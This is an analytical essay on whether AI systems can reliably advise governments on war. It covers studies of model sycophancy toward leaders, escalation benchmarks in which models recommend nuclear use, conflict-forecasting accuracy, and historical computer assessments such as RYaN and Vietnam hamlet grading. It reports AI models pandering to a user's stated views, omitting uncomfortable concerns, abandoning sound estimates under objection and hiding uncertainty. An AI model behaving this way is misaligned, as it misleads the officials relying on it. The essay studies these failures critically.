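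*Pander Score* (2026) defines pandering in a way that researchers can measure. A model panders when its support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent view further than the user's evidence justifies. Suppose a minister gives a system the same file on a planned invasion three times. The system puts the chance of success at 50 percent when he doesn't state his view, 55 percent when he says he favours the attack and 45 percent when he says he opposes it. The ten-point difference between the last two estimates is pandering, because the evidence was the same.

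In the earlier bargaining example, which used invented figures, estimates five points too favourable to each side were enough to rule out a deal. Each government in that example had its own system, but a single sycophantic model could have the same effect. If officials in both capitals hoped to win and asked the same commercial model about the same files, it could give each side an estimate five points too favourable.

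Open agreement is the easiest form of sycophancy to notice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also lists omission, where a model leaves out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable, and certainty matching, where it sounds as sure as its user does. A model may also give up a sound position because the user objects, even without a new argument. In advice on an invasion, omission might mean a briefing that omits fuel. If a minister rejected a pessimistic estimate without giving a reason, the model might make the next one more optimistic, and the minister might conclude that he had corrected a mistake.

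*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) identifies cues in a user's message that can trigger sycophancy, including leading questions, emotional claims and appeals to authority or expertise. A head of government's questions could easily contain all of them.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model agreed sycophantically 93 percent of the time when the prompt was worded casually, 5 percent when it was worded neutrally and 2 percent under an expert framing. These rates come from one experimental set-up that did not involve war plans. If the pattern carries over, a leader who types his thoughts into a chatbot would be much more likely to get sycophantic agreement than a ministry that sends its questions through a formal template. Some leaders do consult chatbots directly. Sweden's prime minister said in 2025 that he used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for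 a second opinion on policy, as Chupilkin notes.

Jensen and colleagues made the closest measurement on security questions by adding sentences to the escalation scenarios saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. When the option was a strategic strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change, and the added sentences made no model significantly more restrained.

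A frightened minister might well describe a crisis in those terms, but the sentences describe the danger, not what the user wants to hear. Every prompt on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons included a local official's opinion, so there was no version without one to compare. To measure sycophancy about war, researchers would need to hold the evidence fixed, change the leader's stated preference and see how far the model's estimate of victory moved.

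The wording of a prompt can change a model's advice even when it reveals no preference. Jensen and colleagues describe work by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt changed a model's decisions. They also describe a finding by Touchent that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English, an effect few officials would expect.

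### Players, advisers and fielded systems

Games in which models play leaders are weak evidence about how models would advise leaders. Payne's models commanded rival powers in contests that always produced a winner. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have come from following the briefing. An adviser's recommendation also goes to a human who can refuse it, although the experiments on automation bias and cognitive surrender show that people don't always refuse bad advice.

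GPT-5.2 was tested in both Payne's games and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. As an adviser on single decisions in the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. In Payne's games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, it used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of games. A 2 percent chance each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 percent of games, so the greater number of decisions can't explain the whole difference. The rest probably comes from the role, the scenarios and the pressure of a continuing contest. The calculation is crude, since it treats every turn as independent and equally dangerous.

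Results also go out of date. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the exact versions they tested, and developers can change a model without notice. Some patterns have lasted longer. Chupilkin's two experiments used different models and somewhat different prompts, but both produced an average score of about 20, and probability of success was among the strongest influences in both. However, a government that buys one model can learn little about it from an average of many.

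Governments won't use these models in the form that researchers tested. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish the model from the software around it, which may give it tools and a memory, and from the complete system, which includes its operators and organisation. Each layer can change how the system behaves. A system that remembers past sessions changes slightly with use, even if nobody updates it. If its memory includes months of conversations with a hawkish defence minister, a test on the day of purchase would be a poor guide to the advice he gets now.

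This objection also applies to the reassuring results. If Payne's games don't show that a ministry's system would recommend nuclear strikes, GPT-5's average score of 2.8 doesn't show that it would recommend peace. Consistent answers don't guarantee restraint either, because Gemini answered the escalation questions most consistently and also chose nuclear use most often.

It is also unclear whether the models lean further towards war than the people they would advise. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and they suggest that future researchers collect some from experts. Experts often disagree sharply about such scenarios, so researchers would need to survey many experts. The comparison would show how the models differ from experts, but not whose advice was better, because the scenarios have no correct answers.

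## How far war and its outcome can be forecast by machine

Real crises, unlike the invented ones in these experiments, have outcomes that anyone can compare with a forecast. A government considering war would want to know whether war is coming anyway, who would win, how long the fighting would last and what it would cost. Researchers have been building programs to forecast violence for more than two decades, though mostly for countries where people are already fighting.

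### Whether a war will start

Forecasting models have few wars between states to learn from. The Correlates of War project, which keeps the standard list of wars, counts fighting between states as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year. It lists 95 such wars between 1816 and 2007, about one every two years. The world's 190 or so states form about 18,000 pairs, so nearly every pair is at peace in any given year.

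*What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) calls violent international conflict "notoriously hard to predict" and notes that few researchers had tried to predict it, since most used statistics to explain past wars. One exception is *Triangulating War* (2018), which fits a model to disputes between states from 1816 to 1990 and then tests it on disputes from 1991 to 2001. This out-of-sample testing guards against models that fit past cases closely but predict new ones poorly. Forecasts improved when the model included measures of the network of relations among states. But the model predicted disputes with at least one death, which are much more common than wars.

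Newspapers are another source for forecasts. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes how reports of tension tend to rise well before a war between states. Using only news available at the time, researchers could predict an outbreak within the next few months "with up to 85% confidence". The method's usefulness depends on how often it would also have predicted wars that never happened.

The record is much richer for violence of all kinds. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program and ACLED, a non-profit, log individual clashes around the world. ACLED's CAST system forecasts how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians there will be in each province in each of the next six four-week periods. ACLED publishes accuracy figures with each week's forecasts, according to its *CAST methodology*. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning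 System, or VIEWS, which forecasts deaths up to three years ahead. British, German and Canadian officials use VIEWS for planning, but PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that governments seldom tell the developers how they use it.

The VIEWS forecasting system correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024 and six of the ten for 2023, according to PRIO (2025). The deadliest wars tend to last for years, so copying the previous year's list would probably have got many of them right too.

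PRIO's forecasting contests show how hard it is to beat this kind of copying. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that most models in an earlier contest did worse than a forecast of no change. For the next contest, 13 teams submitted forecasts of deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. According to PRIO, a benchmark named Conflictology was ahead of every team's model in February 2025, more than halfway through, both for whole countries and for small grid squares. The ranking may have changed by the end of the contest. Conflictology is not based on any theory of war. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) explains that it uses the death counts from the previous twelve months as twelve guesses for the month ahead.

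The method works because violence recurs in the same places. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* draws this conclusion from the earlier contest, and adds that some models did learn to predict changes a few months ahead and that accuracy probably has a limit. These systems are therefore weakest where a leader deciding on war would most want help. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, says in The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* that his team finds three public models, including VIEWS and CAST, useful only where conflict has already begun, and that all models appear unreliable at predicting new conflicts.

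PRIO's list of the ten countries with the highest expected death tolls for 2026 does not include Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. The omission doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. The list ranks countries by their average expected deaths, so Iran could miss the top ten even if the model gave it a small chance of a large war.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a system examines 100,000 cases, such as pairs of hostile states in a given month, and one case in 1,000 ends in war. The system flags 90 percent of the cases that end in war and 5 percent of those that stay peaceful.

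| | War follows | Peace continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or 1.8 percent. For half the alarms to be right, the system could flag at most 90 peaceful cases, a false-alarm rate of 0.09 percent instead of 5 percent. The system is right in 95 percent of all cases, but a program that always answered "no war" would be right in 99.9 percent.

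The alarm still raises the chance of war from 0.1 percent to 1.8 percent, which is a good reason to redirect a satellite or call the other government. But a minister who knows that the system detects nine wars in ten could easily take an alarm to mean that war is 90 percent likely. A government that struck first at every alarm would start about 55 needless wars for each attack it pre-empted.

Real systems have the same problem, and the most popular measure of accuracy, the AUC, doesn't show it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with violence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.93 over a 36-month forecast, but an average precision of 0.27. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over strict and lenient alarm thresholds.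 The model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) uses only records of past violence. It reaches an average precision of 0.30 for fighting that involves a state and beats an older version of VIEWS. The paper also gives that older version's Brier score for attacks on civilians as 0.003, where 0 is perfect. A program that always answered "no attack" would also score close to zero, because such attacks are rare in any one place and month.

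None of these figures concerns wars between states, which are much rarer than local violence. Precision would presumably be lower still.

Claims that a system predicted a particular war need the same scrutiny. Verisk, a risk-analysis company, showed clients its Predictive War Index in late May 2026, three months after the Iran war began, and says the index could have predicted that war, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság (*Adnánk pénzt azért, hogy megjósoljuk a háborút?*, 2026). The index uses machine learning to estimate a country's chance of war over the next twelve months. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how many other countries the index gave an equally high chance of war, and how many of those stayed at peace.

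### Who would win, and at what price

Researchers have much less evidence to work with when they try to forecast who will win a war. The Correlates of War project records who won each war and combines each state's population, industry and armed forces into a single index of power. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) that comparing two states on this index predicts the outcome of their military disputes barely better than random guessing. Their predictions were far better when they applied machine learning to the same data. But most such disputes end in stalemate without a war, so their result is only a rough guide to how an invasion would go.

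A general staff would probably look for comparable campaigns instead. Suppose it finds ten, and eight succeeded. The estimated success rate is then 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 44 percent to just over 97 percent. If the true rate were 44 percent, eight or more of the ten would succeed about one time in 40, and if it were just over 97 percent, eight or fewer would succeed about as often. In the bargaining model, with war costing a tenth of the disputed land, a government that put its chance of winning at 44 percent would settle for 34 percent of the land, and one that put it at 97 percent would demand 87 percent.

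The staff would need about 250 comparable campaigns to narrow the interval to five percentage points either side of 80 percent. The Correlates of War list has fewer than 100 wars between states. The staff also decides which campaigns count as comparable, and if it finds a reason to drop the two failures, its record becomes eight out of eight.

Simulating a campaign many times does not get round the shortage, because every run shares the same assumption about how hard the enemy will fight. If the attacker wins 8,000 of 10,000 runs, the interval is less than one point either side of 80 percent. That interval accounts only for luck inside the simulation, not for error in the shared assumption, which would affect all 10,000 runs.

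A war's death toll and length are even harder to forecast. VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, less than half the 59,600 that the Uppsala researchers had already recorded for 2025 when PRIO published the forecast. PRIO explains that the model allows for the possibility that the war ends, and that its forecasts tend to be conservative. Averaging such different futures may give a number that fits neither. For example, if 56,600 deaths and no deaths were equally likely, the average would be 28,300, even though neither outcome is near that number.

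Things armed forces can count during a war, such as targets struck, are a poor substitute for a forecast of how long it will last. In the Iran war, the United States and Israel struck 13,000 targets within a month, with help from AI software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that there was still no conclusive victory nine months after the first strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that targeting systems don't address whether striking faster and more widely leads to victory, and that leaders have confused the two.

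### Before the invasion of Ukraine

For weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American intelligence agencies publicly warned that it would. They were much less successful at forecasting the outcome. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress early that month that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

French intelligence made the opposite mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* after the invasion that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be enormously costly and so thought Russia would choose another option. He conceded that the Americans had been right about the attack. The French judged the cost more accurately than the Americans, but wrongly predicted that Russia would not invade because Vladimir Putin did not share their estimate.

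To forecast whether a leader will attack, an analyst has to forecast what the leader believes, including his mistaken beliefs. A machine built on the assumption that governments act on the true odds would miss the wars that leaders start through overconfidence, even if it assessed the military balance perfectly. The better its assessment, the lower the probability it might give to such a war.

Few machine forecasts of this invasion can be checked. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) notes that the public VIEWS forecasts for small areas, which began in January 2022, covered only Africa and the Middle East. Rhombus Power, the consultancy whose tests Erskine and Miller mention, says its software predicted the invasion four months ahead with 80 percent certainty, according to a 2024 Associated Press report. Even if it did, one correct forecast is little evidence of good calibration, and the company's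 other forecasts aren't available for comparison.

Researchers can't fill the gap by asking today's language models about 2022, because their training data covers what happened. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites work showing that a model told to pretend it doesn't know an outcome doesn't reason like a model that never learned it.

### Why past wars mislead

Statisticians call a difference between the cases a model learned from and the case it is applied to distribution shift. War constantly produces such differences. A model fitted to the armoured campaigns of the twentieth century has no cases in which cheap drones watch every road near the front, but it will still produce a percentage for such a war, and its output may not reveal the gap.

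Unlike the arrival of new weapons, an enemy's actions can change in response to a forecast. Weisiger argues that adversaries in war quickly learn to avoid being predictable. If a defender learns that the attacker's software expects a weak northern flank, the defender can reinforce the north or leave it looking weak as a trap. The Economist reports a similar problem with social media data, which disinformation campaigns now distort. Scognamillo adds that a forecast of unrest may tempt a regime to crack down in advance. If no revolt follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the crackdown worked.

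Data on the outcomes of wars also leave out the wars that governments considered but didn't fight. Suppose twenty governments consider an invasion, the ten with the best prospects go ahead, and eight of them win. A model trained on those ten will put the success rate at 80 percent, but the other ten governments probably held back because their chances were worse. The model will therefore be too optimistic about governments in a similar position, which are the ones that most need a warning. Data on how wars start have a similar gap. They include the crises that ended in war and many of the public ones that didn't, but few of the plans that a cabinet rejected in private.

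The willingness of an army to keep fighting may be the largest gap in the data. Analysts can count tanks and shells in advance, but they can observe morale mainly in battle. In the summer of 2021 the Afghan army, which was larger and better equipped than the Taliban, collapsed faster than American officials had expected. Half a year later Ukraine's army held out much longer than they had expected. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who headed the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. The two errors were in opposite directions, so adjusting a model to correct the first would have made the second worse.

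### Where short-range prediction has worked

Some of these difficulties disappear when attacks are frequent and the forecast covers only a few days. Raven Sentry, which Silicon Valley contractors built with US special forces in Afghanistan, predicted insurgent attacks on local centres. Colonel Thomas Spahr, an intelligence officer who served there, described it in the US Army journal *Parameters* in 2024. Raven Sentry compared current news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images with records of earlier attacks, and took account of conditions such as weather and moonlight. By October 2020, attacks followed about 70 percent of its highest-rated warnings, those that put the chance of an attack at 80 to 90 percent. Spahr considered it about as accurate as human analysts and much faster. The project ended with the American withdrawal in 2021.

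Raven Sentry was therefore overconfident by 10 to 20 points, while the officials in Friedman's survey were off by 33 points at a similar level of confidence. The two tasks were very different, so the comparison is loose.

It probably succeeded mainly because the Taliban attacked so often. If one case in ten ends in an attack, the classifier from the earlier table, which catches 90 percent of the events and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, will flag 90 of the 100 attacks and 45 of the 900 quiet cases in every 1,000. Two thirds of its alarms are then right, compared with under 2 percent when one case in 1,000 ended in war, even though the software is the same. Frequent attacks also let the developers check each forecast within days and correct the program.

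CAST works under similar conditions. It correctly forecast that the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had been fighting, would see two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. The Economist gives this as an example, not a typical result, but it shows the kind of question such a system can answer precisely. Reliable forecasts also don't reach far ahead. *The geometry of conflict* treats six months as the best compromise for conflict forecasts and twelve as probably beyond the limit of reliable prediction. Even a government that hopes to win a war within six months usually needs to know what will happen if it fails to do so.

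### Language models as forecasters

Language models can attempt any question that can be put into words, even one for which no event data exist. Researchers have measured their general forecasting skill with ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, many from prediction markets. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects Brier scores, where lower is better, from ForecastBench's 2024 results. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096, and the general public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136, or 0.122 when shown a human crowd's forecast.

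Later systems have done better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 0.135 on the paper's own questions, compared with about 0.20 for a GPT-4 model from 2023. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its own system is indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Models have improved considerably since, so the best systems probably now match or come close to good human forecasters on ordinary questions about the news.

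Those averages are not evidence of how well a system forecasts war. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, one of which asks whether a particular state will invade its neighbour. If a system puts the chance at 1 percent and the invasion happens, the forecast is badly wrong and scores 0.98 on that question. But the system's average gets worse by less than 0.001, so it could miss every major war of a decade and still rank first.

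The improvement from 0.136 to 0.122 also came from access to other people's views. A cabinet planning an attack in secret can't consult a prediction market about it, and traders would have little information about the rival's secret plans. The model would have only its own judgment and whatever files the staff chose to supply.

A system's forecasts also depend on the software around its model. Metaculus, a forecasting website, surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament for forecasting bots. It concluded that once everyone uses frontier models, developers' choices about this software account for much more of the difference between bots. A ministry therefore can't assume that its own system will match the score of the model inside it. It may also get no answer to some questions. Two DeepSeek models in the o3 study left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered because the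 company's official service censored them.

Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave Meta's Llama-3.3 sixty days of data on the fighting in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar or Ukraine and asked whether deaths over the next two weeks would rise more than 30 percent above the recent level. Deaths rose that much in 65 of 310 cases, or 21 percent. The published scores imply that the model, when asked only once, raised about 115 alarms and got 25 of them right. That is 22 percent, about the same as if it had raised alarms at random. It caught no escalation in Myanmar.

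The researchers then tried several ways of making the model reflect on its answer. The best had it identify why the evidence was uncertain and respond accordingly, for example by weighing conflicting sources against each other. This version predicted 44 of the 65 escalations, but only about 26 percent of its escalation forecasts were correct. After the researchers rescaled the model's stated confidence, its Brier score was 0.166, the same as for a program that answers "21 percent" every time. Llama-3.3 dates from 2024, and a current model might do much better. But the test conditions were comparatively easy, because the model had recent data on wars already under way.

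In a harder test, researchers gave newer models the news up to 27 February 2026, the day before the strikes on Iran. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* reports that all of them recognised that strikes were close. Asked separately whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave this a fairly high probability, citing progress at talks in Geneva, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it much lower. GPT-5.4 and Gemini therefore leaned towards war or diplomacy depending on the question. Similarly, Friedman's officials gave two rival statements probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent.

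The researchers wrote their questions after the war had begun, partly from interviews with people in the region about the moments they remembered best. The questions covered no crisis that died down. A model that always expected escalation would therefore have done well on the outbreak of this war, and the test would not have revealed its false alarms.

The same study found models more reliable on the war's economic effects than on its politics, whereas in the o3 study they scored better on politics than on economics. Both findings can be right. Many political questions on a benchmark ask whether some change will happen by a deadline, and often it doesn't. During a crisis, the answer depends on decisions by a few leaders, some of whom may not have made up their minds.

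### From a probability to a briefing line

A system could report most of this uncertainty if its designers wanted it to. For their contest, Hegre and colleagues asked each team for up to 1,000 sample outcomes for every place and month instead of a single figure, because an average can hide important differences. In their example, a place with a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths in a month and a 99 percent chance of none has the same average, 1.2 deaths, as a place where one or two people die every month, but only the first needs an evacuation plan.

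For a decision on war, the output would also need to include the number of comparable cases, the system's record on earlier forecasts at the same level, and the assumption that would change the answer most if it were wrong. The entries below are invented, except for the arithmetic.

| What the system reports | What the minister reads |
|---|---|
| The chance of an attack this month is 1.8 percent, up from 0.1. About one in 56 earlier alarms at this level was right. The main sign is troop movement, which also occurred during last year's exercise. | "The system has detected preparations for an attack." |
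| Eight of ten comparable campaigns succeeded, so the success rate lies between 44 and 97 percent. None of the ten involved drones. The result depends on the enemy surrendering once the capital falls. | "The AI assessment is that success is likely." |

Each line on the right is a fair summary by the usual standards of a one-page brief, but the first turns a slight risk into a fact, and the second leaves out the condition on which it depends. A figure can also mislead by looking too exact. In April 2026, for example, the International Organisation for Migration forecast that 304,362 people in Somalia would flee their homes within three months.

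Leaders need the range as well as the average result because they can usually wait before deciding on war. The bargaining model has no option to wait, and only the average counts in it. Another month of reconnaissance might move an estimate based on ten old campaigns to 50 percent, which is a reason to delay, but it would change little if the estimate were based on hundreds of cases. A leader can also use the range to judge how far to trust the machine when an ambassador disagrees with it.

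People may disregard uncertainty even when it is reported to them. Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, describes a wargame in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command. They were told that the extent and duration of the weapon's effects were unclear. Players in a hopeless position, especially those who knew little about nuclear strategy, disregarded this uncertainty and used the weapon in the hope of escaping. Schneider also argues that many AI agents understate their uncertainty and hide it from users, because their makers want users to feel confident. If so, the AI's output will already omit some of the uncertainty before an aide shortens it.

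## Computer models in past decisions on war

Governments used computers to judge the risks and progress of wars decades before language models existed. Enough of the files are now public for historians to compare what officials entered into these systems with what leaders did next, although the most important Soviet files remain closed.

### A score for Soviet strength

RYaN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet programme for detecting an American surprise attack in time to respond. Much of the public account comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board of how US agencies had interpreted Soviet behaviour. The US government partly declassified the review in 2015.

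According to the Board, the Soviet KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, in the late 1970s that it could no longer compare the two superpowers without a computer model. The model went into service in 1979 and held 40,000 weighted data items. These reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the state planning committee sent them secret figures on the budget, the labour pool and currency reserves.

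The model reduced all this to one number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The programme's experts thought a score of 60 would keep the Soviet Union safe from a first strike, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

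Soviet leaders wanted to know about American intentions, but the score measured strength. KGB analysts inferred intentions from it by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might attack, which the computer couldn't test. If the American economy grew faster than the Soviet one, the score fell and the danger seemed to rise, whatever American leaders were planning.

The Soviet model's score may not have been far wrong. US intelligence ran similar simulations, in which Soviet forces that survived a surprise attack could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. But even an accurate score would have fed the fear of attack, because the model's builders had already assumed that Soviet weakness made an attack more likely.

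Nobody has shown how much the model influenced the Politburo, and the Board called its effect on the leaders' thinking unclear. The Board suspected that a computer would appeal to leaders who had almost all trained as engineers, but it found no sign that they had based any contingency plans on the score.

### What Soviet officers had to look for

RYaN also relied on people. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. Warning of an attack became the main task of the KGB's residencies, its offices in foreign capitals.

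Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, uses East German files to reconstruct the signs that Moscow wanted its allies and officers to watch for. They included changes in politicians' routines, troop movements, blood-donation drives, transfers of money to banks in neutral countries and the slaughter of livestock. According to the Nuclear Museum, the London residency also had to monitor how many lights were on in buildings at night and the price of blood, although British donors were not paid.

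Officers with such orders could easily find evidence for what Moscow already feared. In March 1983 a telegram warned them that the United States might disguise its preparations as military manoeuvres, so any large exercise could be a sign of attack. US agencies unknowingly added to the evidence. The FBI noted that some of their double agents had been passing on material, supplied by the agencies, that could be taken to imply plans for a pre-emptive attack.

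Some Soviet-bloc officials saw RYaN's weaknesses. In August 1984 a KGB general, Shapkin, discussed the program with East German intelligence. In the record he sent his minister, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, the East German intelligence chief Markus Wolf (1984) reports that Shapkin warned against being misled by the sheer number of Western military measures. Shapkin added that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not trigger every sign on the list. The list could therefore produce false alarms and miss an attack. Shapkin wanted agents to obtain NATO's actual plans and to fall back on the indicators only where they couldn't get them.

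### How dangerous 1983 was

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert during it. The Board concluded that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American strike, and that the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

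Other historians think RYaN had little to do with it. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers were calm about the exercise. Wolf's note supports the first point, since it dates the KGB's RYaN division to July 1984, eight months after the exercise. The detailed list in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) dates from November 1984. According to Colom Piella, the East Germans also recorded trouble with software, with turning warning signs into data and with finding qualified staff. In 1986, some analysts still thought the computer system could not support decisions.

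Colom Piella suspects that the strength score was not part of RYaN. He thinks that Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, confused RYaN's computer with a separate one in the Soviet defence ministry, and that Washington repeated the mistake. He admits that the German files can't confirm this.

Even if he is right, the officers' part of RYaN was already running. Colom Piella accepts as genuine a February 1983 telegram ordering residencies to search for signs of attack, and East German minutes from that October confirm that the KGB wanted a report every two weeks. "Nowhere near operational" therefore describes the computer better than the officers' work. No public evidence shows that a computer's output alarmed anyone in Moscow during the exercise.

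The exercise could have been dangerous even without RYaN. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) presents a memo by Leonard Perroots, the American general who oversaw Able Archer 83. It also cites signals intelligence that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots decided not to raise American forces' readiness in response. The alert doesn't show what the Politburo believed, since a commander might have ordered it as a precaution.

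US analysts had been too sure of the opposite view. In two 1984 estimates, they stated "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the evidence couldn't support such certainty. It wanted analysts to set out every plausible explanation, how likely each was, and the consequences of dismissing one that turned out to be true. By that method, even a modest chance that the fear was real would have been a good reason to be careful with exercises.

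### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

The Hamlet Evaluation System helped American officials judge whether a war they were already fighting was going well. The US military launched it in South Vietnam in 1967. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes it as a population database combined with monthly surveys. American advisers in each district assessed the local hamlets, the small settlements that made up a village. According to notes of a talk published by Constant, a Brussels arts organisation, the form had 18 questions, IBM machines processed the answers, and the results went back to Washington. Each hamlet received a grade from A, the most secure, to E, with a separate category for those under Viet Cong control.

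The adviser's job was to help make his district more secure, so the grades he sent in also reflected on his own work. The American command knew this could distort the grades. Its researchers examined whether advisers thought it more important to show progress or to report reality, and compared their grades with ratings by residents and hamlet chiefs.

American strategy in those years was to bring the countryside under government control (pacification) and wear down the enemy's forces. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) reports that policy-makers and generals created systems to measure progress in both. The hamlet grades measured pacification, and estimates of enemy strength measured how far the enemy had been worn down. Officials who wanted to show that the war was going well could quote the percentage of people living in secure hamlets.

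If advisers had graded equally generously every month, the monthly total would have been too high, but its rises and falls would still have been right. The trend becomes false when the pressure on advisers to give good grades changes. Public doubts about the war and Washington's need for good news both grew during 1967, so an upward trend in the grades deserved the least trust then.

The share of hamlets graded secure was also too narrow a measure. Even if every grade was correct, it measured government control in the countryside, not the enemy's ability to mount an offensive. In January 1968 the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

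The grades still carried some information. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used them decades later to study killings of civilians and found that the violence varied with each side's control of territory, as existing theories predicted. Random or wholly invented grades would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Advisers could therefore have ranked hamlets fairly well while grading most of them too highly, which forecasters would call good discrimination and poor calibration. The ranking would be enough for a commander choosing where to send troops, but inflated grades could mislead a president deciding whether to continue the war.

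A later version asked advisers more detailed questions and had a computer work out the grade. Advisers could no longer simply choose a higher letter, though the grade still depended on their answers.

### Casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

After Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, American analysts published forecasts of the losses that would result from driving the Iraqis out. The war went ahead despite these forecasts, which turned out to be far too pessimistic.

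The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) compares several forecasts of the Gulf War. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a combat model, a set of equations for how quickly two armies wear each other down. Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel, based his model on losses in past battles and testified to the House Armed Services Committee in December 1990. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, published his estimate just before the bombing began.

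| | Expected length | Americans killed |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein | Ground attack succeeds within 15 to 21 days | 1,049 to 4,136 |
| Dupuy, preferred scenario | 30 to 42 days | 1,154 |
| Mearsheimer | A week or less | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Outcome | Ground war of about four days | About 150 by enemy action, just under 400 in all |

The figures for actual deaths come from Brookings' *Counting Casualties*. Most of the deaths not caused by enemy action were due to accidents or friendly fire. The Los Angeles Times (1991) put American deaths in the ground war at 79. It also cited an earlier forecast by the Center for Defense Information of at least 10,000 deaths in a twelve-week drive to Baghdad, a campaign the coalition never attempted.

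Even the bottom of Epstein's range was about seven times the number killed by the enemy. Most forecasters relied on models and data developed for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, according to Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam*. Barry Posen, another political scientist, based his estimate of losses on Normandy in 1944 and the Arab-Israeli wars, in which both armies fought hard. "The Iraqis didn't resist," Epstein told the Los Angeles Times afterwards. A model that assumed they would resist could have been wrong by thousands even if all its other numbers were right.

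Dupuy later reran his model with revised assumptions, and it gave 70 Americans killed in the ground war, close to the reported 79. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) cautions that he didn't publish the details, so nobody can check the result. Even an exact match would show only that the model can give the right answer with assumptions chosen after the outcome is known.

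Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* gives Dupuy's method more credit, finding its forecasts far more accurate than those of the US Third Army's planners. That may be so, but the planners' forecasts were a poor standard of comparison, since Dupuy's preferred figure was still more than seven times the number killed by enemy action.

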